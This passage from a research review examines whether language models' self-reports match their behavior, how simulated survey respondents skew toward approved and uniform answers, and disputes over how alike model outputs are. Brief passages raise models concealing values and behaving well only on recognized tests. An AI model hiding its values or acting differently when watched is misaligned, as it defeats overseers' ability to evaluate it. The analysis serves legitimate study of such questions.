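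| Empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness | No consistent pattern |
| Responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness | No reliable relationship with human ratings |

The result for neuroticism could fit social desirability bias, since the models that described themselves as calmest gave in most often to users who disagreed. But the result for openness points the other way for the same task and models. With only 12 models, each run 27 times, a few accidental differences between models can easily look like reliable links.

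If models had a strong general tendency to flatter themselves, it should also have shown up in Contreras's self-ratings. Every model did reject a deferential description of itself, with scores between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. But on responsiveness, which Contreras describes as a broad "good assistant" factor, scores ran from 1.49 to only 3.79. These levels are hard to interpret, because the factor analysis determined which way each statement counted. On guardedness, the flattering answer isn't even obvious, since developers want their models to be careful but users dislike needless refusals.

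Models may also understate some traits. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 described itself as about average on responsiveness, while people rated it among the most responsive models. Similarly, values inferred from models' free text showed stronger benevolence than their questionnaire answers did.

### Why a mismatch doesn't show that a model is hiding something

A model is hiding a value only if it holds that value stably and reports a more flattering one. When the gap between self-reports and values has no consistent direction, as when one model overstates its caution and another understates it, error is a simpler explanation than concealment.

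One source of error in models' self-descriptions is a lack of self-knowledge, since the reward in training doesn't depend on whether those descriptions are accurate. Contreras suggests that training produces a coherent description of a helpful assistant without making the behavior match it. An inaccurate self-description therefore isn't necessarily deceptive, just as a person can be honestly wrong about how much he interrupts others.

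Models have no obvious reason to misreport the length of their answers, yet their self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote. The verbosity scale covers disclaimers and unrequested offers more than length, so word count is an imperfect test, but the correlations with counts of disclaimers (0.26) and offers (0.35) were also low. If self-reports are this inaccurate about harmless habits, social desirability bias isn't needed to explain why they are inaccurate about caution or deference.

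The question format can also create a mismatch between self-reports and behavior. Besides the 240 statements, Contreras gave the models 60 multiple-choice items that described a situation and asked which response they would give. Both formats covered the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Because the two self-reports disagree, behavior can't match both, even if no model is hiding anything.

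*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier studies establish a gap between self-reports and behavior but not its cause, which could lie in the questionnaire, the context of the questions or the model. The study starts with the conditions that should make self-reports most accurate and then relaxes them. It replaces questions about a specific behavior with broad Big Five items, and measures the self-report and the behavior in separate sessions instead of one. It also compares models that differ in their settings with models that differ in their personas. If a gap appears only after one of these changes, researchers have a good idea of its cause. A model that habitually hides its values should show a gap under every condition.

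People's self-reports are only modestly linked to their behavior too, partly because a general attitude is one of many influences on a single decision. Researchers can usually predict behavior better from self-reports when they combine many actions, and a fair test of models would also combine many actions.

A flattering self-report may hide a tendency, be accurate, or be learned text. Given these results, learned text best explains why models differ on questionnaires, because the differences depend on the format, shift easily with a persona, and mostly fail to predict what the models do.

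Models' self-reports may still be accurate for traits that all the models share, because a correlation can only show accuracy where models differ. If all 25 models are courteous and all report it, their self-reports are correct, but a correlation can't show this. The studies can therefore undermine the claim that one model is more courteous than another, but not the claim that both are courteous.

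Concealment has the least support. Impulsiveness is the only trait that models might be concealing, and a second, unrelated measure would need to give the same unflattering result. Researchers could give models and people the same impulsiveness questionnaire and the card game, then check whether the models take more risks than people with the same questionnaire scores.

Even a perfect match between self-report and behavior would not prove that models are candid, because a model that was good at hiding a value would also behave well on any task it recognized as a test. Models are less likely to mistake conversations with real users for tests.

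### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied such conversations at Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude in one week of February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on judgment and not mainly on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. For each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values the assistant had stated or shown through its choices. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the list could include "personal agency".

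The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Trained models also named transparency and professionalism when ValueLex asked them for their values. In these two respects, Claude behaves in ordinary use much as such models describe themselves, which supports the reading that models describe their shared traits accurately.

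The support is limited because a Claude model chose the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behavior because its training emphasizes helpfulness. The instructions may have added to this tendency by telling the labeling model to look for places where the assistant helped users achieve what they valued, which almost any competent answer would do.

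Undesirable values were rare. Labels such as "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appeared in less than 0.16% of the conversations, and most appeared in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. They were concentrated in particular tasks, and the researchers passed some cases to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method can therefore find undesirable values that a model expresses openly, and help trace what users were asking for. A jailbroken answer shows that the model can express such a value, but not that the value guides its ordinary behavior.

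The low percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often Claude acts on bad values. The privacy rules removed values that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which are the most likely to be unusual. The researchers also left out the more factual conversations, which made up over half of the sample and could include work in which a model cuts corners. People who checked 80 conversations found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. But a sample that small would almost certainly not include a value that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, so the check can't show how many such cases the labeling model missed.

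A value that Claude kept out of its wording would be even harder to find. Huang and colleagues accept that conversations alone can't fully determine a system's underlying values. Two answers can read equally well even if one omits an option for a bad reason, and a labeling model from the same family might not flag the omission. Helping someone with a cover letter also gives a model no chance to seek power, so the rarity of "dominance" in such chats is weak evidence of how the model would act if it controlled a company's servers.

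## Simulated survey respondents who are too agreeable and too similar

Researchers also use language models to stand in for survey respondents. They give a model the profile of a real or invented person, ask it a survey question, and repeat this with hundreds or thousands of profiles. This method, which some call silicon sampling, is much cheaper and faster than asking people.

Social desirability bias does more damage in simulated surveys than in a model's description of itself. Surveys measure how many people hold each view, including views that few people like to admit to. If a simulated respondent gives the approved answer where a real person would have given another, the results leave out that person's view, and a researcher who has only the simulated survey can't tell that it's missing.

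### A shifted mean and a narrowed spread

A simulated sample can be wrong because its average answer is too close to the socially approved one, or because its answers vary too little. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and agreeing is the socially approved answer. The table shows how many respondents give each answer in this invented survey and in three simulations of it.

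| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.02 |
| Shifted mean only | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 3.5 | 1.02 |
| Narrowed spread only | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Both errors | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

The 20 people who strongly disagree are missing from all three simulations. When only the spread narrows, the 20 people who chose 4, the most approving answer anyone gave, are also missing, and a pull toward approval can't explain their absence.

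Social desirability bias can also narrow the spread of answers, because respondents who already give the approved answer don't change theirs, while the others shift toward it. But this shifts the mean too, so a narrow spread around the correct mean needs another explanation.

If a share *p* of respondents says yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the spread can't narrow unless the mean shifts. Moving from 60% to 90% approval cuts the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.30, while moving from 40% to 60% leaves it at 0.49.

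### Political opinions in a simulated American sample

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey with 5,441 respondents. They gave each simulated respondent a race, age, gender, ideology, party, level of church attendance, interest in politics and habit of discussing it. One profile describes a 43-year-old Black man who is slightly liberal, politically independent and doesn't attend church. They drew each characteristic separately at random, in the proportions of the real sample, so some combinations are implausible, and they compared only the overall results with the real survey.

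Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered ten questions on topics such as climate change, gay marriage and gun regulation. Five annotators agreed on the most socially desirable answer to every question except the one about the current economy. For example, they chose "increase" over "decrease" or "no change" for government spending to help people pay for health insurance.

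Chapala and colleagues measured the shift toward approved answers with a desirability gap:

- gap = (model score − human score) / range

For questions like the one on health insurance, the score is the share of respondents who choose the approved answer, and the range is 1. For questions with a graded scale, the score is the average answer, with higher numbers for more approved answers, and the range is the length of the scale. GPT-4.1 mini had a gap of 0.198 on health insurance, so the share favoring an increase was about 20 percentage points higher in its sample than among people.

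The researchers also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It reflects any difference between the distributions, including in spread, but not the direction of the difference.

All three models leaned toward the approved answers more than real respondents did. The average gap was 0.224 for Llama 8B, 0.117 for Llama 70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1 mini. Real respondents also have a motive to give approved answers, so these figures measure only how much further the models leaned.

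Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini clustered their respondents on the approved answer, making them both too agreeable and too similar. Llama 70B instead polarized its respondents, putting too many at the extremes and too few in the middle. Its average answer still leaned too far toward the approved one overall, although on gay marriage it chose the approved answer less often than people did, with a gap of −0.169.

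Political leaning could also explain the shift. On all nine questions, the approved answer is also the one that left-leaning respondents prefer, so a left-leaning model would produce a positive gap even if social approval had no effect on it. The question on drug addiction is a better test because liberals and conservatives differ by only 0.18 on it, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 on seven of the other questions. The gap was still about 0.30 for both Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. Liberals and conservatives differ even less on gender roles, where Llama 8B had a gap of 0.240 but GPT-4.1 mini had one of −0.048. Politics therefore probably doesn't explain the whole shift, but this evidence comes from only two questions.

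### Which prompts moved the answers toward people's

Chapala and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt:

- They rewrote the questions to ask what "this respondent" would think, and made the wording of four questions more neutral.
- They reversed six of the questions, for example by asking whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
- They told the model to value logic and evidence over emotion.
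- They promised that there were no correct answers and that nobody would judge the responses, as surveys on sensitive topics often do.

They also tested the third-person wording without the other edits. The table shows the average change in divergence and then the average change in the size of the gap. Negative numbers mean the answers moved closer to people's. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval across questions excludes zero.

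| Prompt change | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third person only | −0.039\* / −0.064\* | +0.028 / +0.029 | −0.017 / −0.043\* |
| Third person and neutral wording | −0.026 / −0.065\* | +0.005 / +0.043 | −0.019 / −0.050 |
| Reversed questions | +0.026 / +0.012 | +0.121 / +0.157 | +0.146 / +0.114 |
| Appeal to logic | +0.009 / −0.051 | +0.015 / −0.018 | +0.042\* / +0.042\* |
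| Promise of no judgment | −0.003 / −0.043 | +0.007 / +0.020 | +0.043\* / +0.065\* |

The third-person wording worked best but left most of the bias in place. For GPT-4.1 mini, it reduced the average size of the gap from 0.198 to about 0.155. It didn't help Llama 70B, which had less of this bias to remove.

The promise of no judgment made GPT-4.1 mini give socially approved answers more often and vary them less. Like Malberg and colleagues' result with a promise of confidentiality, this is evidence against the idea that models give such answers because they expect someone to judge them. But the promise may also have signaled that the question was sensitive.

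The third-person wording may work because it weakens the model's sense of being evaluated, because it asks the model to predict another person's answer instead of speaking as that person, or because it reduces the model's tendency to agree with the user. Chapala and colleagues list all three possibilities, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

Researchers need to check more than the mean. On income inequality, the full rewording moved GPT-4.1 mini's average answer closer to people's, reducing the gap by 0.043, but made the overall distribution of its answers less like theirs, increasing the divergence by 0.047.

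The improvement also depends on the question. Chapala and colleagues repeated the full rewording with GPT-4.1 mini and questions from the World Values Survey in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. The rewording clearly reduced social desirability bias in all three countries for only two of the eight questions with an approved answer, one about strong leaders and the other about the environment and the economy.

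### A workplace survey with 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a spring 2020 survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees rated 68 statements about their work performance, engagement with work and attitudes toward change. The researchers gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the profiles of 100 of these employees. The profiles included age, education, role and sector, but not the employees' answers.

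The prompt told the models to use the full scale and not to adjust their answers for social desirability. The researchers added this instruction because several models had drifted to the middle of the scale in trial runs without it. Even with the instruction, the models' answers varied far less than people's. For each item, the researchers divided the standard deviation across simulated respondents by the standard deviation across people. For the median model, this ratio was only 0.55 on the work performance items and 0.47 on the engagement items.

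The study doesn't directly measure whether models shift toward socially approved answers, but its results don't suggest that they do. The models' average answer was 0.49 points lower than people's, which on its own proves little because some items describe bad conduct, and denying those also lowers the average. But a shift toward approved answers should produce firm denials of bad conduct and firm claims of good conduct, and so more answers at the ends of the scale. The models' share of answers at the ends was instead 22 percentage points lower than people's, and their share at the midpoint was 17 points higher.

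A simpler explanation for the narrow spread is that a profile leaves out most of what makes people differ. The variance of people's answers (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

- total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within profiles

Suppose profiles account for 25% of the variance in human answers. A model that gave every respondent the correct average answer for their profile would reproduce only that 25%, so its standard deviation would be √0.25 = 0.5 times the human one, even though it had no bias toward any answer. The observed ratios of 0.55 and 0.47 correspond to about 30% and 22% of the human variance.

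Another experiment in the study fits this explanation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a profile at a time and measured how far the answers moved. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved them by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Switching between higher and secondary education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though only 15 of the employees had no more than secondary education. The models reproduced these group differences at roughly the right size, so they mostly lacked the variety found among people with similar profiles. Two managers of the same age in the same sector can feel very differently about their jobs, but their profiles contain little that would lead a model to answer differently for each.

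This doesn't rule out some influence from social desirability bias. All the main runs included the instruction against it, so the study can't show how large the bias would have been without that instruction. A useful comparison would add questions with no socially approved answer, such as whether people prefer to work in the morning or the afternoon. If the answers to those questions varied just as little, desirability would not be the main cause.

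The lack of variety matters even to researchers who care only about relationships between answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each model's simulated data to build a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. For 20 of the 37 models, the formula was less accurate than predicting average performance for every employee.

### Why averaging the models made the match worse

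Combining many forecasts often gives a better forecast because individual errors cancel out. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried this by averaging the answers of the 37 models for each profile. They scored every sample from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the human data across five properties, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between them. The averaged answers scored 0.560, while the individual models scored between 0.586 and 0.814.

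An invented example with four employees and one item shows what averaging does to the spread.

| Respondent | Person's answer | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

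Each model has the correct mean and about 45% of the human spread. The models assign high and low answers to different employees, so these cancel out when averaged, and the average has only 15% of the human spread. If the averages were rounded to whole numbers, all four employees would answer 3.

Averaging also can't correct an error that the models share. If all three answered half a point too low, their average would be half a point too low as well. A researcher who wants variety could instead take each respondent's answers from one randomly chosen model. In the example, this would give a spread of about 0.59 on average, well above 0.24 but far below the human 1.58.

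The narrower spread explains only part of the drop to 0.560. Up to 0.20 of the score depends on whether attitudes toward change affect performance through engagement as strongly as they do among people. The averaged answers got zero on this part, as did five of the single models. With full marks there, the average would have scored 0.76. But averaging did damage the distribution of answers much more than the correlations. The average scored 0.629 for distribution, lower than nearly all the single models, and slightly above the median for correlations.

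Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also conclude that the models are too similar to each other. On the same kind of score, pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.73, while the median model's similarity to people was 0.71. The difference is small and the two figures aren't strictly comparable, so this is weak evidence that the models are too alike. The study shows much more clearly that each model's simulated respondents are too similar to one another.

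### Low scores that a model failed to recognize

A model can also infer a person's profile from what they say. *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PACIFIC, a dataset of 1,200 stated preferences on 20 everyday topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferences and labeled them with Big Five traits. For example, someone who enjoys concerts only from the standing area near the stage gets a high score for extraversion. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the labels in a sample of 200.

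The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to infer traits from 200 such preferences. It identified high scores on all five traits but got only 0–40% of the low scores right, depending on the trait. For low agreeableness, the figure was 5%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias. They argue that training with human feedback led the model to treat low scores as negative, and that it then avoids giving them to users out of politeness. They note in support that Gemma was much more accurate when it rated multiple-choice answer options, which describe an action instead of a user. It was right 85.69% of the time overall and about 92% on low agreeableness.

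Neuroticism is a problem for this explanation. It is the one trait on which a low score is flattering, so social desirability bias should make a model better at recognizing low scores than high ones. Gemma instead recognized the high scores but only 40% of the low ones.

PACIFIC's labels partly support the social desirability explanation. In PACIFIC, high neuroticism means preferring safety and comfort, such as a three-hour layover between flights, and low neuroticism means accepting risk to save time. Choosing safety may well be the more socially approved answer. But then the result depends on an unusual definition of the trait and provides little evidence about whether models avoid unflattering descriptions.

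A habit of giving high scores would explain the pattern even if desirability played no role. If the test counts only whether a score is high or low, a program that always answered "high" would get all the high cases right and none of the low ones, for 50% overall, compared with Gemma's 54.5%. Meyer and colleagues found a similar response bias in personality questionnaires.

The better results for answer options don't show that Gemma's errors came only from a politeness bias against giving users low scores. If they had, its recognition of high scores should have stayed the same, but its accuracy for high conscientiousness fell from 100% on preferences to 63.75% on options. The change of material affected its scoring in both directions, perhaps because the options are shorter and give fewer clues.

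Zhao and colleagues' own results are evidence against their claim that the failure leads to poor recommendations, such as suggesting something new to a person who likes routine. When Gemma was given five relevant preferences and had to pick the option that suited the user, it was right 74.5% of the time for users with low scores and 51.5% for users with high scores. It could use a preference for routine without labeling it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, was right at least 97.5% of the time for low scores on every trait.

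Gemma's labels vary too little and shift toward high scores, which are flattering on only four of the five traits. Half of the preferences in the test had a low label, but if Gemma marked every case it missed as high, about 95% of its labels were high and nearly all users looked the same.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to rate emotional stability instead of neuroticism, and introversion instead of extraversion. A model that tends to give high scores would describe the same users as stable and introverted, while a model biased toward flattering descriptions would call them stable but avoid calling them introverted.

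## Whether different models give the same answers to open questions

Some agreement between models is inevitable on survey questions, because they offer only a few fixed answers. Open questions allow many more answers. For example, a metaphor about time can compare it to almost anything. If different models still make the same comparison, people who use different chatbots will get the same ideas.

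*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models already give similar answers to open questions. The title refers both to one model repeating itself and to different models converging on similar answers. A later critique accepts much of the paper's data but disputes what its measure of similarity shows.

### Measuring how similar two texts are

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings usually get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

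- similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in the first list by the number in the same position in the second, then adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Real lists are much longer, but as a short example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24 on top and 5 × 5 = 25 on the bottom, for a similarity of 0.96. (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 12 − 12 = 0 on top, for a similarity of 0.

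A similarity score reflects two texts' topic, language, format and tone as well as their ideas, so two advertisements for the same phone case can score high even if they make different points. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their ideas, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what other pairs of texts would score.

### A hundred questions for 25 models

Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English messages that users had sent to GPT-4. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that allow many good answers. About 58% of these ask for creative content, and 15% ask for help with brainstorming.

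For the main experiment, the researchers chose 100 of these questions and had people confirm that they were open-ended. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered every question 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. For each combination of model and question, the researchers averaged the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations. Randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

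Min-p, a word-sampling method meant to add variety, reduced the repetition only somewhat, and 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of slim phone cases with bold designs, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two other models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so this is weaker evidence that models across the industry are converging.

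Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each question and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 should have come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

### How automated judges rate equally good answers

Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human rater. If two answers are equally good but the reward model scores one higher, training will favor that one and the other may become rare.

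Jiang and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 50 questions and had 25 people rate each of the 750 answers. They also collected 12,500 judgments comparing pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, the score was how predictable the answer was to the model. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

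Even an excellent judge would show part of this drop. When answers are almost equally good, the small differences between their average ratings come largely from which raters were chosen, and a judge can't predict that. Strong disagreement among raters has a similar effect, because it makes an average of 25 ratings less precise. A fairer test would split the raters into two groups and check how well one group's averages predict the other's for the same answers. If they did so much better than the reward models' scores, the problem would be in the reward models.

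The correlations also don't show which answers the reward models favor. They could be wrong in a different direction on every question, which wouldn't necessarily push all models toward the same answer.

### One river and a long tail

In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* asks 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers form two clusters when plotted in two dimensions. The larger cluster compares time to a river and the smaller one compares it to a weaver.

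In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A two-dimensional map of the models' answers captured only 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so it could easily hide smaller groups. To avoid relying on embeddings, the researchers recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to, using Claude Fable 5 to label 735 of them and labeling the other 15 themselves.

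| Time as | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. Another 32 images appeared less often, so the answers had one dominant image and many rarer ones, with no second cluster around the weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in 3.3%.

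This corrects the description but makes the answers look more alike. Much of the variety in rarer images comes from 132 answers that listed several metaphors to choose from, which only five of the 15 models tended to do. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

Time is also an unusually favorable example for Jiang and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including love, travel and the internet, which they chose before collecting any answers. Individual models repeated themselves more when writing about time than about any of those topics.

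### What a score above 0.8 can show

Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the comparison with random pairs. A blurb introducing a new religion and an explanation of what would happen with twice as much oxygen in the air have almost nothing in common, so any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar by comparison. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* concedes that these pairs only give a sense of the scale and aren't a matched baseline.

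A stricter comparison uses answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among the original answers by having Claude Fable 5 sort the answers to 15 questions by main idea, and by using an algorithm to group the embeddings of the answers to 50 questions. The table shows how similar answers from different groups were.

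| How the answers were grouped | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| By a language model reading the text | 0.703 | 20% |
| By an algorithm using embeddings | 0.723 | 32% |

Many pairs therefore pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea. But even with min-p, 61.2% of Jiang's pairs passed it, two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this remaining difference is real.

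This is weaker evidence of a hivemind than it may seem. The 61.2% includes pairs that share an idea, but the stricter comparison excludes them. Any group, including a group of people, would show a gap if some members had the same idea. The figure also comes from answers by the same model, so it is little evidence of similarity between models. The lowest average similarity that Jiang and colleagues report between different models, 0.71, is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas.

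The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. If similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is between complete separation and complete mixing, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

### Whether a different prompt is enough

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from the min-p result that developers would have to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method does not show whether other remedies would work, especially as the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected show no gain in diversity. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* instead describes training as one part of a broader solution.

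Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request in five ways, all of which made the embeddings more varied. One version told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would choose and then pick a different one. Another asked it to answer as a poet known for startling images. The poet version raised the number of independent directions in which the pooled answers spread from about 44 to 120, averaged over the 12 topics.

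The effect on ideas was smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But it couldn't classify 39–45% of the answers, up from 20%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

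In an earlier experiment, reported in *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and a range of models the same creativity tests, including one that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than people's were, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. Prompts that asked for more creativity increased the variety slightly, but not to human levels, according to a summary of earlier work in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025).

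### Comparing models with people

Neither side of the dispute knows how people would have answered the original questions. This matters because "time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and 80% of people might choose it too. Most people would also complete "as busy as a" with the same word, which wouldn't make them a hivemind. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three questions but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

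For *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took human answers from OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages written by volunteers. They selected 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human replies, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, with similar settings.

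| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. The larger gap of 0.200 comes from comparing one model's repeated answers with single answers from several people, and nobody knows how much one person's answers would vary over 50 attempts. Davey and colleagues defend this second comparison because most people hear from many others but consult the same chatbot, so one model's repetition could narrow what its users read. Switching between models closes about half of the larger gap.

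Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did. The eight exceptions all involved two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English. Different models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, where people's were more alike.

The models wrote about four times as much as people, averaging 2,337 characters to people's 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model's answers and people's. The gap also appeared with two other embedding models and with a simple count of shared letter sequences. But Davey and colleagues ran these checks only on answers from the same model. The comparison between different models, which matters more for the hivemind claim, used only one embedding model and full-length answers.

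Shared style could account for part of that gap. In Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, model answers with different ideas had a median similarity of at least 0.70, above the human average of 0.657 in the multilingual study. The two studies used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that models write in a similar style even when the ideas in their answers differ. Volunteers' replies vary much more in length, formality and care.

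The prompts may also favor agreement. Davey and colleagues call them open-ended, but selected them by the number of human replies and then at random, without Jiang's extra check. If some prompts have a best answer, good models should agree on it. This might help explain why the gap between a model and people was larger in languages that the model could translate into more accurately. They interpret this larger gap as a possible trade-off between performance and diversity, but don't claim that one causes the other.

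The study therefore supplies part of the missing baseline. Models' answers to ordinary chat prompts are probably more alike than people's, at least in wording and style. But the study doesn't show how many people would choose the river, or whether models have fewer ideas than people. Finding out would require several hundred people to answer Jiang's questions under supervision, and raters to sort the human and model answers by idea without knowing who wrote them.

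Until someone does this, the dispute is less settled than either paper's title suggests. Both teams find that a model asked the same thing repeatedly gives very similar answers, and this is still true of newer models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. The critique shows that a score above 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers share an idea, but it gives no reason to think that models are as varied as people.

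### A common answer is not necessarily an approved one

The evidence so far does not show that social desirability bias makes models alike. Comparing time to a river is conventional, but no more socially desirable than comparing it to a thief. A model that always picks the most common phrase will repeat itself even if it isn't biased toward admirable answers. Similarly, simulated survey respondents can vary too little without being too agreeable.

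Book reviews are a better test of a connection, since they can be kind or harsh. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared human and model reviews of 742 books. Average sentiment in people's reviews of a book ranged from 0, entirely negative, to 1, entirely positive. For Meta's Llama 2 chat model, most books scored above 0.85, so its reviews narrowed toward praise. But in the same study, GPT-4's solutions to programming problems also used a narrower range of algorithms than people's, and there the models leaned toward correct and efficient code. Models' answers can therefore narrow toward whatever raters or users prefer, not only toward what is socially approved.

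In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) separately measured how favorable book reviews were and how varied they were. They grouped sentences from human reviews by meaning, described each review by the topics it mentioned, and sorted the reviews of each book into five broad viewpoints. The table shows each source's average star rating, the standard deviation of its ratings, and how many of the five viewpoints appeared in its reviews. The ratings come from a subset of ten books.

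| Reviewer | Rating (1–5) | Spread | Viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.52 | 1.30 | 4.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.07 | 0.57 | 1.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.40 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.11 | 0.35 | 1.54 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 3.11 | 0.73 | 2.11 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.16 | 0.41 | 1.87 |

Every model's reviews were much less varied than people's, but only three models gave higher ratings than people did. Gemini had the fewest viewpoints, yet its ratings were slightly lower than people's, so a model can lack variety without rating generously. However, the text of Gemini's reviews was more positive than its star ratings, with an average sentiment of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.03 for people. A model that gives ordinary ratings may therefore still tend toward pleasant wording. When Gemini wrote as 300 different personas, its reviews covered 98% of people's topics but still only 1.64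 viewpoints, and its average rating fell to 3.02.

To link the similarity of models' answers to social desirability, researchers need questions on which the most common human answer isn't the most admired one. Suppose they ask people and two models for a sentence in which a character explains why she took her job, and both models' answers vary much less than people's, but for different reasons.

| Reason | People | Model that overuses common answers | Model that overuses approved answers |
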